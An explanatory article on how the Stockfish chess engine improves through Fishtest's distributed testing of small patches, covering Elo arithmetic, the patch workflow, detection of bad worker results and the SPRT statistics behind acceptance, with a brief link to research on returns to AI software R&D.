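# How Stockfish improved through distributed testing of small patches, and what the case says about AI research

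## Chess engines and how their strength is measured

Stockfish is a free, open-source chess engine, a program that takes a position on the board and returns the move it rates highest. Chess Programming Wiki's *Stockfish* reports 196 contributors up to version 15.1, released in December 2022. Most of their changes were small, such as a different number in a formula or one more condition for skipping a line of play. Since 2013 the developers have tested such changes on Fishtest, a system that uses volunteers' computers to play thousands of games between the engine with the change and the engine without it. They keep a change only if it passes a statistical test. In August 2020 they also made one very large change, giving most of the work of judging positions to a small neural network.

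### How an engine chooses a move

As Thompson, Ge and Manso explain in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022), every chess program combines search, which looks ahead to positions that could arise, with evaluation, which estimates how good each of those positions is.

The engine starts from the position on the board and tries each legal move, then each reply, then each answer to that reply. A single move by one player is called a ply. Together the moves form a tree, with positions as its nodes and moves as its branches. The evaluation gives the position at the end of each branch a number, which is positive if White stands better and negative if Black does. The engine then works backwards by a rule called minimax. Each earlier position takes the highest value among the positions that follow it if it is White's turn, or the lowest if it is Black's, because each player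 will choose the move that is best for them.

Searching deeply is difficult because the tree grows so quickly. In an example from Thompson and colleagues, a game with ten moves in every position produces 10,000 positions to evaluate after four plies and 1,000,000 after six. Chess has 20 legal moves at the start and usually many more later. According to the Stockfish documentation, plain minimax would get stuck at an estimated depth of eight plies, maybe ten, even at millions of positions a second.

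Alpha-beta pruning removes most of this work without changing the answer. Suppose White has two candidate moves. The engine has searched the first and found that White keeps an advantage of 0.3 pawns against Black's best reply. It then turns to the second move, and the first Black reply it tries leaves White half a pawn down. Black may have an even stronger reply, but White will already prefer the first move, so the engine skips the rest of Black's replies. Throughout the search it tracks two scores, alpha (the score White can already secure) and beta (the score Black can already hold White to), and it abandons a position once the value can no longer fall between them. The engine prunes more when it tries good moves first. With ten moves in every position and perfect ordering, the six-ply search needs 1,999 evaluations instead of a million.

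Engines can't order moves perfectly without already knowing which moves are best. They approximate perfect ordering through iterative deepening, in which they search to depth 1, then depth 2, and so on, using the results of each search to order the moves for the next.

Alpha-beta gives the same value as full minimax, but Stockfish adds many shortcuts that can change the result. It prunes moves that look poor, searches other doubtful moves to a reduced depth, and extends the search along lines that look important, such as checks. According to the documentation, version 15.1 considered only about 1.5 moves per ply at a depth of 50. These shortcuts make Stockfish miss some short forced mates that plain minimax would find at a lower depth. People chose the conditions and thresholds in each shortcut, and others can try to improve them.

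Evaluation can be adjusted in just as many places. The simplest form adds up material, counting a pawn as one, a knight as about three and a rook as five. Stockfish's classical evaluation, which was written by hand and was the only one the engine used until August 2020, had many more terms. The Chess Programming Wiki lists terms for the square each piece stands on, how freely the pieces can move, pawn structure, control of space and king safety, with weights that changed as the game moved towards the endgame. *Learning to Play*, a 2026 text on reinforcement learning and games, notes that alpha-beta search with a heuristic evaluation worked well for chess. It reports that no scientist managed to find successful heuristics for Go, so Go programs had to learn their knowledge from data or from games against themselves.

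A more careful evaluation takes longer to compute, so the engine examines fewer positions and looks less far ahead. Most programs compromise between speed and careful evaluation. AlphaZero, which DeepMind presented in 2017, went to one extreme by using a large neural network to evaluate positions. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) gives its speed as 80,000 positions a second, against 70 million for Stockfish. AlphaZero nevertheless won 28 games of a 100-game match and lost none. The two programs ran on very different hardware, so the match does not isolate the effect of better evaluation, but it does show that a program can search almost 900 times more slowly than its opponent and still win.

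### What one Elo point means

A new evaluation term may improve the engine's judgement but also slow it down, and developers can't tell which effect is larger by reading the code. They find out by having the engine play games, and they express the result in Elo, the rating scale that Arpad Elo devised for chess players. The scale has since spread to sports, online games and, for a short time, Tinder (University at Buffalo, *Analyzing Cognitive Tendencies From Chess Data*, 2024).

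A player's score in a match is the number of points divided by the number of games, with one point for a win and half a point for a draw. If one player's rating exceeds the other's by d, the Elo formula predicts this score for the stronger one:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Equally rated players each have an expected score of 50%. A player with a 100 Elo lead is expected to score 64%, with 200 Elo 76%, and with 400 Elo 91%. The part of the curve near zero matters most for engine development, because a new version is nearly always almost equal in strength to the old one. The slope there is ln(10)/1600, or about 0.00144, so one Elo adds about 0.144 percentage points to the expected score. Over a thousand games, a version that is 1 Elo stronger can expect 501.4 points instead of 500.

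Only differences between Elo ratings are meaningful. Giving an engine an absolute rating requires an opponent whose rating is already fixed, and lists that use different opponents are hard to compare. The differences also depend on the conditions of play. Strong engines draw almost all their games from balanced openings, and draws reduce the measured gap. In an example from the Stockfish documentation, an engine convincingly wins a match with 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws. Its 58.5% score corresponds to a lead of only about 60 Elo, while the same wins and losses without the draws would give about 390. Testers can lower the draw rate by starting games from positions that favour one side, which widens the Elo gap although the engines have not changed.

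Elo also gives a rough measure of how much speed matters. Thompson and colleagues collected chess programs from 1957 to 2019 and found that ten times the computing power was associated with 242 more Elo. At that rate, an evaluation term that slows the engine by 1% loses about 1 Elo, and it must improve the engine's judgement by more than that to make the engine stronger. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because the figure is a correlation across six decades in which the software improved too.

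### Why small gains need very long matches

The result of any single game depends a good deal on chance. If two equal engines never drew, each game would score 0 or 1 point, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. Draws reduce the standard deviation, to about 0.35 points when about half the games are drawn.

Over N games, the standard deviation of the average score is 0.35 divided by the square root of N. To tell a gain from zero at 95% confidence in a match of fixed length, the gain has to reach 1.96 of these standard deviations. For a gain of 1 Elo that means

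1.96 × 0.35 / √N = 0.00144

which gives N of about 227,000 games. Because of the square root, halving the gain quadruples the match.

| Gain in Elo | Games needed in a fixed-length match |
|---|---|
| 1 | 227,000 |
| 2 | 57,000 |
| 5 | 9,100 |
| 10 | 2,300 |
| 20 | 570 |

These numbers understate how many games are needed for a reliable test. In a match of 227,000 games, a version that is truly 1 Elo better will reach the threshold only half the time, since its measured result is as likely to fall below its true strength as above it. Detecting such a version four times out of five takes about 464,000 games.

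Engine authors had worked out this arithmetic themselves. In the forum thread *Estimating ELO difference*, Kai Laskos gave the error of a match, at two standard deviations, as 695 × √(4s(1−s) − D) / √N Elo, where s is the score, D the share of draws and N the number of games. The 695 is the reciprocal of the slope, 0.144 percentage points per Elo. H. G. Muller used a rougher formula in the same thread, 560/√N, which assumes a standard deviation of 0.4 per game and 7 Elo per percentage point.

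In *more on engine testing*, Robert Hyatt, who wrote the engine Crafty, reported four matches of 800 games each between Crafty and five opponents. Crafty's ratings were −18, −17, −12 and −33. Hyatt had changed nothing between matches, yet the best and worst results differed by 21 Elo, which a developer testing a small change might have mistaken for its effect. He then posted two runs of about 25,000 games, again with Crafty unchanged, that gave +2 and −19 with a stated error of only ±4. Muller accepted the differences between the short matches as ordinary chance, but argued that a gap as wide as the one between the long runs should almost never occur, so the games could not have been independent and something in the set-up was broken. Hyatt denied this at some length. I think Muller has the better statistical argument, because the formulas above all assume independent games, and playing more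 games does not correct a fault in how the tester runs them.

### Stockfish before Fishtest

Stockfish began as a copy of Glaurung, an engine whose code the Norwegian Tord Romstad had published. According to the Stockfish website, Marco Costalba took the code of Glaurung 2.1 in November 2008, changed it and released the result as Stockfish 1.0. The name alludes to the dried fish that Norway sells to Italy, Costalba's country. Romstad and Joona Kiiski joined Costalba, and Glaurung faded away.

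At the time of version 1.6, Stockfish's developers already put most of their effort into testing. In the forum thread *Stockfish direction and improvements*, Costalba said the only secret was to devote 90% of time and resources to testing, because a great many ideas that looked good had failed in real games. Romstad said they used 1,000 games at one minute per player to check a new feature, and thousands of even faster games to tune parameters automatically. He would have preferred slower games, but the team did not have the hardware.

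A thousand games leave a margin of error of about 15 Elo either way, assuming noise of 0.35 points per game. A feature worth 3 Elo would lose such a match about one time in three, and one that weakened the engine by 3 Elo would win equally often. The team could therefore detect big improvements and bad mistakes, but for smaller changes the match was not much better than a guess. Other engine developers had the same problem. One participant in *On engine testing again!* used 1,800 games against four opponents. The team behind Rybka, a leading commercial engine, was an exception. It ran 80,000 games per test and claimed to measure changes as small as 1 Elo. Hyatt doubted that claim with some justification, since 80,000 games at the same noise level still leave a margin of about 1.7 Elo.

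Engine developers also disagreed about which opponents a new version should play. Playing the previous version requires fewer games. If both versions instead play a set of other engines, each result has its own error, and Muller, in the thread *testing*, estimated that measuring a difference of 1 Elo this way takes about 750,000 games. But matches between nearly identical versions can exaggerate the difference in strength. In *Stockfish question*, Hyatt warned that a change to the search might gain 30 Elo against the old version and only 5 against other engines. Costalba agreed but considered the exaggeration useful. He replied that he only needed to tell good patches (proposed changes to the code) from bad ones reliably, which did not require an accurate Elo figure, and that an exaggerated difference is easier to see.

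The remaining problem was the number of games. Playing 227,000 games to test a single patch, one after another at a minute per player, could occupy a machine for about 315 days. Gary Linscott's answer was Fishtest, which spreads the games of each test over many computers. Costalba announced it in *Fishtest Distributed Testing Framework* with the release of Stockfish 3 in the spring of 2013.

Fishtest also produced a record that people who study progress in AI rarely have. They want to know whether more research effort brings a proportional gain in efficiency, or more, or less, a question that becomes pressing if AI systems start to do AI research themselves. For most software they have only an average rate of improvement over several years. For Stockfish, as the research institute Epoch AI explains in *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, they can measure effort by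 the number of tests run and results by the Elo gained with each update. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, plot the results from 2013 to 2024, converted into the computing power that each gain saves. The curve rises steadily through many small gains and jumps once, in 2020, when Stockfish added its neural network. It is still debatable whether effort should include only the people who work on the leading chess engines or everyone in the world who does research on game-playing programs.

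## How a patch is submitted, tested and merged

Each small gain in Erdil and colleagues' curve began as a patch that one person wrote and other people's computers tested. On 28 February 2026, Stockfish's maintainers merged a typical patch by Ryan Hirsch, titled "More NMP when improving". Its commit message, the note recorded with the change, lists two tests totalling 185,352 games. The message appears in *Dev Builds » 20260228-1058* (2026) on Next Chess Move, a site that plays development versions of Stockfish against an older release.

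NMP stands for null-move pruning, one of the shortcuts in Stockfish's search. The engine tries passing instead of moving. If a shallow search shows that the player who passed is still so far ahead that the opponent would have avoided the position, the engine stops searching that position, because a real move is nearly always better than none. Stockfish's code labels a position "improving" if the evaluation has risen since the same player's previous turn. Hirsch proposed using the shortcut more in such positions. Pruning more saves time but makes the search miss more, so he needed games to find out whether the change helped.

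### From an idea to a test request

An author copies Stockfish's code on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and makes the change on a separate branch, leaving the official version, called master, unchanged. The project's guide for authors, *Creating my first test*, calls for one idea per test and as little code as possible. The guide uses the term "hippopotamus" for a patch that adds ten lines or more.

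The author then compiles the engine and runs a command called bench, which searches a fixed set of positions and counts how many positions the engine visits during the search. Hirsch's version visited 2,534,375. The count works as a signature because almost any change to the search or the evaluation alters it, while renaming a variable does not. Anyone who compiles the same code can check that they get the same number.

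The author enters the code's address, the branch name, the signature and a short description on Fishtest's website, and chooses a type of test. Someone then has to approve the request. Stockfish's *Fishtest Server Setup* provides separate accounts for creating and approving tests. Approval protects both the queue and the volunteers, whose computers will compile and run the author's code.

Hirsch created his first test at 14:28 UTC on 25 February. Fishtest stores its records in MongoDB, whose identifiers begin with the time of creation, so the links in his commit message show when each test was created.

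### How the workers play the games

The approved test joins a queue on the server. According to Stockfish's *Welcome to Fishtest*, a worker that connects to the server downloads the source code of both versions, a collection of openings and a game manager. The game manager is a program that starts the two engines, passes moves between them and keeps the clocks. The worker compiles both engines for its own processor and begins a batch of games.

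Volunteers' machines differ in speed, and a fast one searches deeper in ten seconds than a slow one does. Each worker therefore measures its speed at the start of a test and adjusts the clock, as Costalba explained when he presented the system. If a standard machine gets 10 seconds for a game, a machine that is half as fast gets 20, so both examine about the same number of positions. Machines that search fewer than 540,000 positions a second per thread are too slow to take part.

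One adjustment can't remove every difference in hardware. Some processors have AVX-512 instructions, which speed up a neural network more than they speed up hand-written rules. According to the Stockfish project's FAQ, the results of matches between a recent version and Stockfish 11, the last release without a network, depend on how many such machines are connected. This affects tests of ordinary patches much less, because both versions evaluate positions in nearly the same way.

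The workers play each opening twice, with colours reversed, and Fishtest counts the two games as one result, called a game pair. In Hirsch's first test, 22,942 pairs ended level. The patched version won 10,757 pairs by 1½ points to ½ and lost 10,389 by the same margin. It won both games in 331 pairs and lost both in 317.

A worker reports to the server every eight games, so a volunteer who switches off the computer loses four games on average, or about two minutes of work at the faster time control. The server uses each report to update a sequential probability ratio test (SPRT), which stops once the evidence favours one of two hypotheses strongly enough, so the number of games is not fixed in advance. According to the guide, authors should never stop a standard test themselves unless they find a serious bug early on.

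### Short games, then long ones

A standard patch has to pass two tests. The first is at short time control (STC), where each player has 10 seconds for the game plus 0.1 seconds per move. If the patch passes, its author requests a second test at long time control (LTC), with 60 seconds plus 0.6 seconds per move. Hirsch requested his second test at 03:10 on 26 February, less than 13 hours after the first.

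| Hirsch's patch | STC | LTC |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 89,472 | 95,880 |
| Wins | 23,291 | 24,537 |
| Losses | 22,895 | 24,098 |
| Draws | 43,286 | 47,245 |
| Score of the patched version | 50.22% | 50.23% |
| Apparent gain in Elo | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Time on a single core | about 31 days | about 200 days |

The last row assumes 30 seconds for an STC game and three minutes for an LTC game, the durations the project gives its volunteers. An LTC game takes six times as long, so rejecting bad patches in the first stage saves computing time.

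The second stage also catches patches that help only in fast games. Results can differ sharply between time controls, as parameter values tuned by the developer FauziAkram showed in February 2026. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260218-0454* (2026) lists two passed tests at a time control much slower than LTC, with apparent gains of about 4 and 3 Elo. At STC the same values won 4,420 games and lost 4,704, a deficit of nearly 6 Elo. FauziAkram ran the STC test to confirm the loss, and the maintainers merged the change anyway. The standard route would have rejected it at the first stage. If an author expects a patch to do better with more thinking time, the guide allows tests at 180 seconds plus 1.8 per move, or at 60 seconds plus 0.6 on eight threads.

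There is no reliable figure for the share of submitted patches that pass each stage. Fishtest publishes the result of every test, but the project's guides give no pass rate, and a simple count of passes would be hard to interpret because contributors often submit the same idea several times with different numbers. If one of five attempts passes, the success rate is 20% counted by test but 100% counted by idea. The project regards four or five attempts as the limit, because every further attempt gives a worthless idea another chance to pass by luck. Contributors may also combine two trivial patches that narrowly failed and test them together.

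The guide does estimate the chances of passing for patches that only make the program faster. A speedup of about 0.25% has an even chance of passing STC, and one of about 0.7% has an even chance of passing LTC. A speedup of 1% passes 85% of the time. These figures show how small an improvement Fishtest can detect, but the overall pass rate also depends on how many submitted patches are real improvements and how large those improvements are.

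### Review and merge

After the patch passed LTC, Hirsch opened a pull request, asking the maintainers to add the patch to the official version. They merged it at 10:58 on 28 February, 68.5 hours after he created the first test.

Passing both tests does not guarantee a merge. Reviewers check that the code is clean and the branch is up to date with master, and they expect a complicated patch to bring a larger benefit than a simple one. They also want a commit message that explains the reasoning and, if possible, suggests what others could try next.

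The maintainers sometimes accept a patch with mixed results. On 1 November 2025 they merged a change to how Stockfish stores information from earlier searches. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20251101-1002* (2025) lists a pass at STC after 134,144 games and a failure at LTC. In a separate trial on 6,554 test positions, the patched engine found 3,437 forced mates and the unpatched one 3,337. Fishtest counts only the results of games, so a person had to decide how much weight to give the additional mates.

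Reviewers also make mistakes. In May 2026 the maintainers removed a patch that they had already merged. Robert Nurnberg explains in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260519-1641* (2026) that the two tests cited in the pull request had used different versions of the code. The merged version had passed at LTC but failed at STC. The patch's author had also tested it only against the looser standard for changes that need not make the engine stronger, although a change this substantial should have had to show a gain. The error was in matching the tests to the code, which people do by hand, and not in Fishtest's count of the games.

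### How Fishtest catches bad workers

Fishtest accepts results from strangers' computers, so it needs some protection against bad data. A worker may be overloaded, causing its engines to run out of time, or its owner may send invented results. Fishtest looks for both with a chi-squared test, which measures how far a set of counts departs from what is expected. Stockfish's *Fishtest Mathematics* describes this as the method for finding workers whose results deviate from the rest.

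The SPRT assumes that every worker has the same probabilities of winning, drawing and losing a game pair, which gives Fishtest something to compare each worker with. In Hirsch's STC test the patched version lost 23.9% of all pairs, drew 51.3% and won 24.8%. A worker that played 1,000 pairs should therefore report about 239 losses, 513 level pairs and 248 wins. Suppose it reports 310, 480 and 210 instead. For each of the three counts one squares the difference between the observed and the expected number and divides by the expected number. The sum is

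(310 − 239)²/239 + (480 − 513)²/513 + (210 − 248)²/248 ≈ 29

A healthy worker would exceed 13.8 only about once in a thousand times, so chance is a poor explanation for 29. In this simplified example, the worker contributed only about 2% of the pairs in the test. But the patched version finished just 198 points above an even score over the whole test, and this one worker would have reduced that surplus by about 54 points, more than a quarter.

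The page for each test on Fishtest shows how far each worker's results deviate from the average and colours the figure green, yellow or red. With thousands of workers, a single red figure may be chance, and the project treats it as a concern only if the same worker gets one regularly. Authors can also have Fishtest purge suspicious results automatically. The guide suggests switching this off for patches that affect time management or behave differently on different operating systems, since results may then differ between workers even when nothing is wrong.

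The check would not catch someone who invented results with the same proportions as everyone else's. Such results would do limited harm, because they would mostly repeat what the honest workers had already found. To push a bad patch through, a cheat would have to report results that differ from the others, or supply enough of the games to move the average.

### Fishtest in 2013 and now

When Costalba presented Fishtest in May 2013, it was a web application that Linscott had written mainly in Python. Developers could create and follow tests in a browser, and the server could fetch each developer's code from GitHub. A program called cutechess-cli managed the games on each worker. Workers ran Linux or Windows and needed at least four cores. Only people with an account could create tests, but the system's code was open to everyone.

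Other engine authors had much simpler testing systems. Jon Dart, who wrote the engine Arasan, told Costalba that his was a few scripts. One, "scatter", sent a new version to his test machines, and another, "gather", collected the results.

The basic design has lasted. The server still uses Python and MongoDB, and workers still compile the engines themselves. When it released Stockfish 17.1 in 2025, the project announced that it had replaced cutechess-cli with Fastchess, a newer game manager, and simplified the server's configuration. Stockfish's *Contributing to Fishtest* requires the worker program to run on several operating systems and on much older versions of Python than the server needs, because the project can't choose what its volunteers have installed. Volunteers can now take part with a single-core computer, and Stockfish's *get involved* page offers a graphical program for Windows.

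Some of the growth in capacity came from better software. A worker with many cores plays many games at once, and each engine needs the neural network, which takes up about 100 MB. After version 17.1, the developers let engines on the same machine share one copy in memory. According to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260801-0446* (2026), this substantially increased the number of games Fishtest could play.

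The number of volunteers also grew. According to the Chess Programming Wiki, there were 1,130 testers and 162 developers in June 2018, and 2,226 testers and 363 developers in July 2024. When the project released Stockfish 16 in 2023, it said Fishtest could run tests on tens of thousands of cores. This is the latest direct figure for cores, and it describes peak capacity.

By autumn 2026 Fishtest had played over 10.3 billion games and used more than 20,900 years of processor time. That is about 64 seconds per game, which is plausible for a mixture of STC and LTC. It also equals about 1,500 cores running continuously since early 2013, so the tens of thousands of cores can't have been typical of the whole period.

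The number of tests is less certain because the daily counts that Erdil and colleagues use end in 2024. If the average test took 50,000 games, 10.3 billion games would amount to about 200,000 tests. The true average may be quite different, so this is only an order-of-magnitude estimate.

### What more computers can and cannot speed up

The games in a test can run in parallel because no game depends on another. Tests of different patches can run in parallel too, but they compete for the same workers. The server allocates work according to priorities that people can change. According to the guide, authors should avoid running too many tests at once because this greatly reduces the throughput of each.

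Hirsch's two tests needed about 5,500 hours of processor time, so ten thousand cores could have played all the games in just over half an hour. But almost three days passed between his first request and the merge, because his tests shared the workers with other tests and people had to act between the stages. Adding cores would shorten the delay from sharing workers but not the delay from waiting for people to act.

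Some steps also have to happen in order. The LTC test can't begin until the STC test has passed. The maintainers merge patches into a single official version, called master, so each merge changes the version that later patches have to beat. Fishtest has a button that copies the details of a passed STC test into a new LTC request, but according to the guide, it should be used only if master has not changed in the meantime.

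This moving baseline limits how many ideas developers can usefully test at the same time. Suppose two developers each find that Stockfish plays better if it prunes slightly more, and both patches pass against the same master. Once the maintainers merge the first, the engine may already prune as much as it should, and the second may add nothing or even weaken it. Checking this with a new pair of tests as long as Hirsch's would take about 230 days on a single core. If the maintainers merge the second patch without retesting it, they are trusting that the two gains add up. The risk is small for patches to unrelated parts of the engine and larger when many people adjust the same few lines.

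People still think of the ideas, write the code, approve the tests, set the priorities and decide what to merge. The Stockfish project lists only three active maintainers for the engine, and they have to review submissions from hundreds of developers. Their hardest decisions concern patches that reorganise the code without changing how Stockfish plays. Fishtest can confirm that such a patch does not crash the engine or slow it down, but it cannot measure whether the code has become easier to read. According to the guide, this is partly a matter of taste, and contributors whose patches are rejected should not start an endless discussion.

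## The statistical test that accepts or rejects a patch

In December 2012, a few months before Costalba announced Fishtest, Joona Kiiski played a match of 10,040 games to check a feature that had added 70 lines to Stockfish's code. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20121215-1018* reports a gain of 2 Elo, plus or minus 2.7. A second match of 8,680 games gave a gain of 0.8 Elo. Neither match could show that the feature helped, and Costalba removed it because such a small gain did not justify the extra code.

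Testers running fixed-length matches are also tempted to stop early. Kai Laskos, in the forum thread *Maximum ELO gain per test game played?*, simulated a 12,000-game match in which the tester checks the score every 1,000 games and stops once the lead exceeds two standard deviations. A patch that adds no strength would pass 2.3% of the time if the tester checked only at the end, but it passed 9.1% of the time with the extra checks. The SPRT, which Abraham Wald devised in the 1940s, lets the tester check after every game because its stopping limits account for the repeated checks.

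### Two hypotheses and a running total

The tester starts with two hypotheses about the patch's true gain. Under H0 the gain equals a lower bound, and under H1 it equals an upper bound. For example, the bounds might be 0 and 2 Elo, with a standard deviation of 0.35 points per game, which corresponds to 51% draws. If the two versions are equally strong, each wins 24.5% of the games. If the patched version is 2 Elo stronger, its expected score is 50.288%, so with the same share of draws it wins 24.788% and loses 24.212%.

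A win is therefore 1.0117 times as probable under H1 as under H0, a loss is 0.9883 times as probable, and a draw is equally probable under both. To combine the evidence from many games, one multiplies these ratios or, more conveniently, adds their logarithms:

LLR = sum over all games of ln( probability of the result under H1 / probability of the result under H0 )

This running total is the log-likelihood ratio (LLR). A win adds 0.0117 to it and a loss subtracts 0.0118. Losses count for slightly more because a version that only breaks even is doing worse than H1 predicts.

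The test stops when the LLR leaves the range from −2.94 to 2.94. These limits come from the error rates the tester is willing to accept. Let α be the probability of passing a patch whose gain is exactly at the lower bound, and β the probability of failing one at the upper bound. The limits are

upper limit = ln((1 − β)/α), lower limit = ln(β/(1 − α))

With both error rates at 5%, the upper limit is ln(0.95/0.05) = ln 19 = 2.94.

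Each sequence of results that takes the total to the upper limit is 19 times as probable under H1 as under H0. If these sequences together have a probability of 95% under H1, they have a probability of 95%/19, or 5%, under H0. The same argument applies to the lower limit, with the hypotheses exchanged. It holds however many games a sequence contains, so checking after every game doesn't increase the chance of error.

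The limits are slightly inexact because the last result usually pushes the total a little past them. Fischer and Ramdas (2024) point out in *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot* that Wald's usual limits therefore do not guarantee the chosen error rates. The problem is minor for Fishtest, where a single game moves the total by about 0.01. Michel Van den Bergh, the mathematician who worked out much of Fishtest's statistics, still corrected for it in *A SPRT implementation using pentanomial frequencies and a simulation tool*.

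A pass means that the results fit a gain of 2 Elo much better than a gain of zero. This will often happen if the true gain is 1.5 Elo, so a patch that passes may gain less than 2 Elo.

### How many games a test takes

If the true gain is 2 Elo, wins outnumber losses by just enough to raise the LLR by an average of 0.0000338 per game. The test ends near 2.94 in 95% of cases and near −2.94 in the other 5%, so the average final total is 0.9 × 2.94 = 2.65. Dividing this by the average rise per game gives the expected length:

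2.65 / 0.0000338 ≈ 78,000 games

A gain of 1 Elo lies halfway between the bounds, so the LLR has no tendency to rise or fall. It wanders until chance takes it to one of the limits. For a random walk of this kind, the expected length is the square of the distance to the limit divided by the variance of a single step:

2.94² / 0.0000676 ≈ 128,000 games

Under the same approximation, a patch passes with probability 1/(1 + 19^(−x)), where x is its true gain, rescaled linearly so that the lower bound is −1 and the upper bound is 1.

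| True gain in Elo | Chance of passing | Expected games | Core-hours at STC |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.01% | 29,000 | 240 |
| −1 | 0.3% | 43,000 | 360 |
| 0 | 5% | 78,000 | 650 |
| 0.5 | 19% | 109,000 | 910 |
| 1 | 50% | 128,000 | 1,070 |
| 1.5 | 81% | 109,000 | 910 |
| 2 | 95% | 78,000 | 650 |
| 3 | 99.7% | 43,000 | 360 |

The last column assumes 30 seconds per game. At LTC each figure is six times as large, so a test of 78,000 games takes 3,900 core-hours.

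A fixed-length match with the same two error rates would need about 160,000 games, regardless of the patch's strength. The SPRT halves that number for patches at either bound and reduces it much further for patches that clearly weaken the engine. This matters because most patches do not improve the engine.

Halving the distance between the bounds quadruples the length of the test, because each game then provides half as much evidence and the true gain lies half as far from the midpoint. With bounds of 0 and 1 Elo, a patch at the upper bound would need about 313,000 games on average, and one at the midpoint about 513,000. In simulations reported in *SPRT and narrowing of (elo1 - elo0) difference*, a forum participant called Ajedrecista halved the distance while keeping the true gain at the midpoint, and the average length rose from 30,720 games to 122,159.

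Individual tests vary widely around these averages. In the second set of simulations, about a tenth of the tests ran past 256,000 games, Fishtest's limit for such tests at the time, and the longest took 933,396. One real test had reached 233,707 games with an LLR of only 0.72 when Uri Blass, in *SPRT questions*, asked whether it would be better to accept the patch and stop. The measured gain was almost exactly halfway between the bounds. Ajedrecista simulated 10,000 continuations from that score, and 66% passed, after an average of about 287,000 games in total.

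Blass had a reasonable case. The patch seemed to gain about 1.3 Elo, plus or minus 0.8, so it was probably an improvement, and the remaining games would mostly determine whether the gain was large enough. But letting testers stop whenever the score looked convincing would bring back the problem Laskos had simulated. Lowering the upper bound in advance is a safer way to accept gains of this size.

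Larry Kaufman, who worked on the engine Komodo, complained in *sprt and margin of error* that the SPRT took too long to accept very large gains. He matched Komodo searching to a depth of eight plies against the same engine at seven. The test stopped only after 149 wins, 30 losses and 94 draws, when the lead was more than seven times the usual 95% margin. The narrow bounds cause this delay. In the example above, even a version that won every game would need more than 250 wins in a row, because such a result is improbable under both hypotheses and each win favours H1 only slightly. Van den Bergh replied that wasting a few hundred games on a huge improvement hardly matters, because the savings come from tests of tiny ones.

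### Five outcomes instead of three

The calculation so far treats every game as independent, but the two games of a pair start from the same opening, so their results are related. If the opening favours White, each version tends to win with White and lose with Black. Counted separately, these decisive games add to the apparent noise, even though the pair ends in a tie, as it should for two equal engines.

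Fishtest therefore records the score of each pair of games, which can be 0, ½, 1, 1½ or 2 points. Statisticians call this a pentanomial model, whereas a trinomial model uses the wins, draws and losses of individual games. In simulations with bounds of 0 and 10 Elo and a true gain of 10, Van den Bergh's program needed an average of 1,809 games with the pentanomial model and 2,191 with the trinomial one. The extra games made the trinomial test more accurate than intended, as it passed 97% of the patches instead of 95%.

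The number of games saved by scoring in pairs depends on the openings. *Fixed nodes games and the pentanomial model* (Van den Bergh, 2019) found that the variance of the results was about 15% lower than the trinomial model implied. The saving is now much larger. In the STC test of Hirsch's patch, the standard deviation is 0.359 points per game when calculated from wins, draws and losses, and 0.258 when calculated from pairs. The variance is the square of the standard deviation, so it falls by 49%, and a test with the same bounds in ordinary Elo needs only about half as many games.

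The choice of openings is the likely reason. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Sequential Probability Ratio Test* recommends balanced openings for weak engines and lopsided ones for strong engines. Lopsided openings produce more decisive games, but many of these cancel out within a pair of games.

### Estimating the noise during the test

The two hypotheses don't provide enough information to calculate the LLR. A gain of 2 Elo determines the expected score but not the share of games that end in draws. Statisticians call this share a nuisance parameter because the test depends on it, even though it isn't what is being tested.

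If the tester assumes a standard deviation of 0.35 points per game when it is really 0.5, the LLR moves about twice as fast as it should, and the test passes 19% of the patches at the lower bound instead of 5%. With the opposite mistake, the test takes about twice as long as necessary.

Early versions of Fishtest handled draws with a model called BayesElo, which has its own rating scale and a separate parameter for the draw rate. Van den Bergh had suggested using it. In *The SPRT without draw model, elo model or whatever*, he called the procedure needlessly roundabout, attributed his suggestion to his inexperience in statistics at the time, and proposed the generalized SPRT instead.

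The generalized SPRT estimates the nuisance parameters from the games themselves. For each hypothesis, the program finds the frequencies of the possible outcomes that best fit the results so far, subject to the condition that they give the expected score which the hypothesis requires. It calculates how probable the results are with each set of frequencies and takes the logarithm of the ratio. When the two versions are almost equal in strength, the answer is close to

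LLR ≈ N × (s₁ − s₀) × (s − (s₀ + s₁)/2) / σ²

where N is the number of games, s the score of the patched version, s₀ and s₁ the expected scores under the two hypotheses, and σ the standard deviation per game estimated from the pairs.

The generalized SPRT saves developers from guessing the draw rate and from the errors and wasted games that a bad guess would cause, but its guarantee is weaker than the original SPRT's. Stockfish's *Statistical Methods and Algorithms in Fishtest* says that it behaves like the SPRT asymptotically, as the error probabilities approach zero. Developers have to rely on simulations to check that it works at error probabilities of 5%. In Van den Bergh's simulation of the pentanomial test, the pass rate was 95.0%, matching the designed 95%.

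### Normalized Elo

With bounds in ordinary Elo, the length of a test still depends on σ, and therefore on the openings and the time control. Developers would have to revise the bounds every time the draw rate changed if they wanted tests to take about as long as before. Normalized Elo removes this dependence by dividing the advantage by the noise:

normalized Elo = 347.4 × (s − 0.5) / σ

The factor of 347.4, or 800/ln(10), makes normalized and ordinary Elo agree for nearly equal engines when no game is drawn and σ is 0.5. When σ is smaller, the same ordinary gain converts to more normalized Elo. For example, Hirsch's patch had an apparent gain of 1.54 Elo at STC, which is 2.98 normalized Elo at a σ of 0.258.

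If n₀ and n₁ are the bounds in normalized Elo and n is the measured gain, the formula for the LLR becomes

LLR ≈ N × (n₁ − n₀) × (n − (n₀ + n₁)/2) / 347.4²

The formula no longer includes the standard deviation. For Hirsch's 89,472 games with bounds of 0 and 2, it gives 89,472 × 2 × (2.98 − 1) / 347.4², or 2.94, which is the upper limit. In these units, a test with these bounds takes an average of about 160,000 games if the true gain is at either bound and 262,000 if it is at the midpoint, whatever the draw rate.

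These lengths are about twice those in the earlier example because the bounds are closer together in ordinary Elo. At Fishtest's current STC noise level, 2 normalized Elo is only about 1 ordinary Elo. Under this system, less noise lets a test of the same length detect a smaller gain instead of shortening the test.

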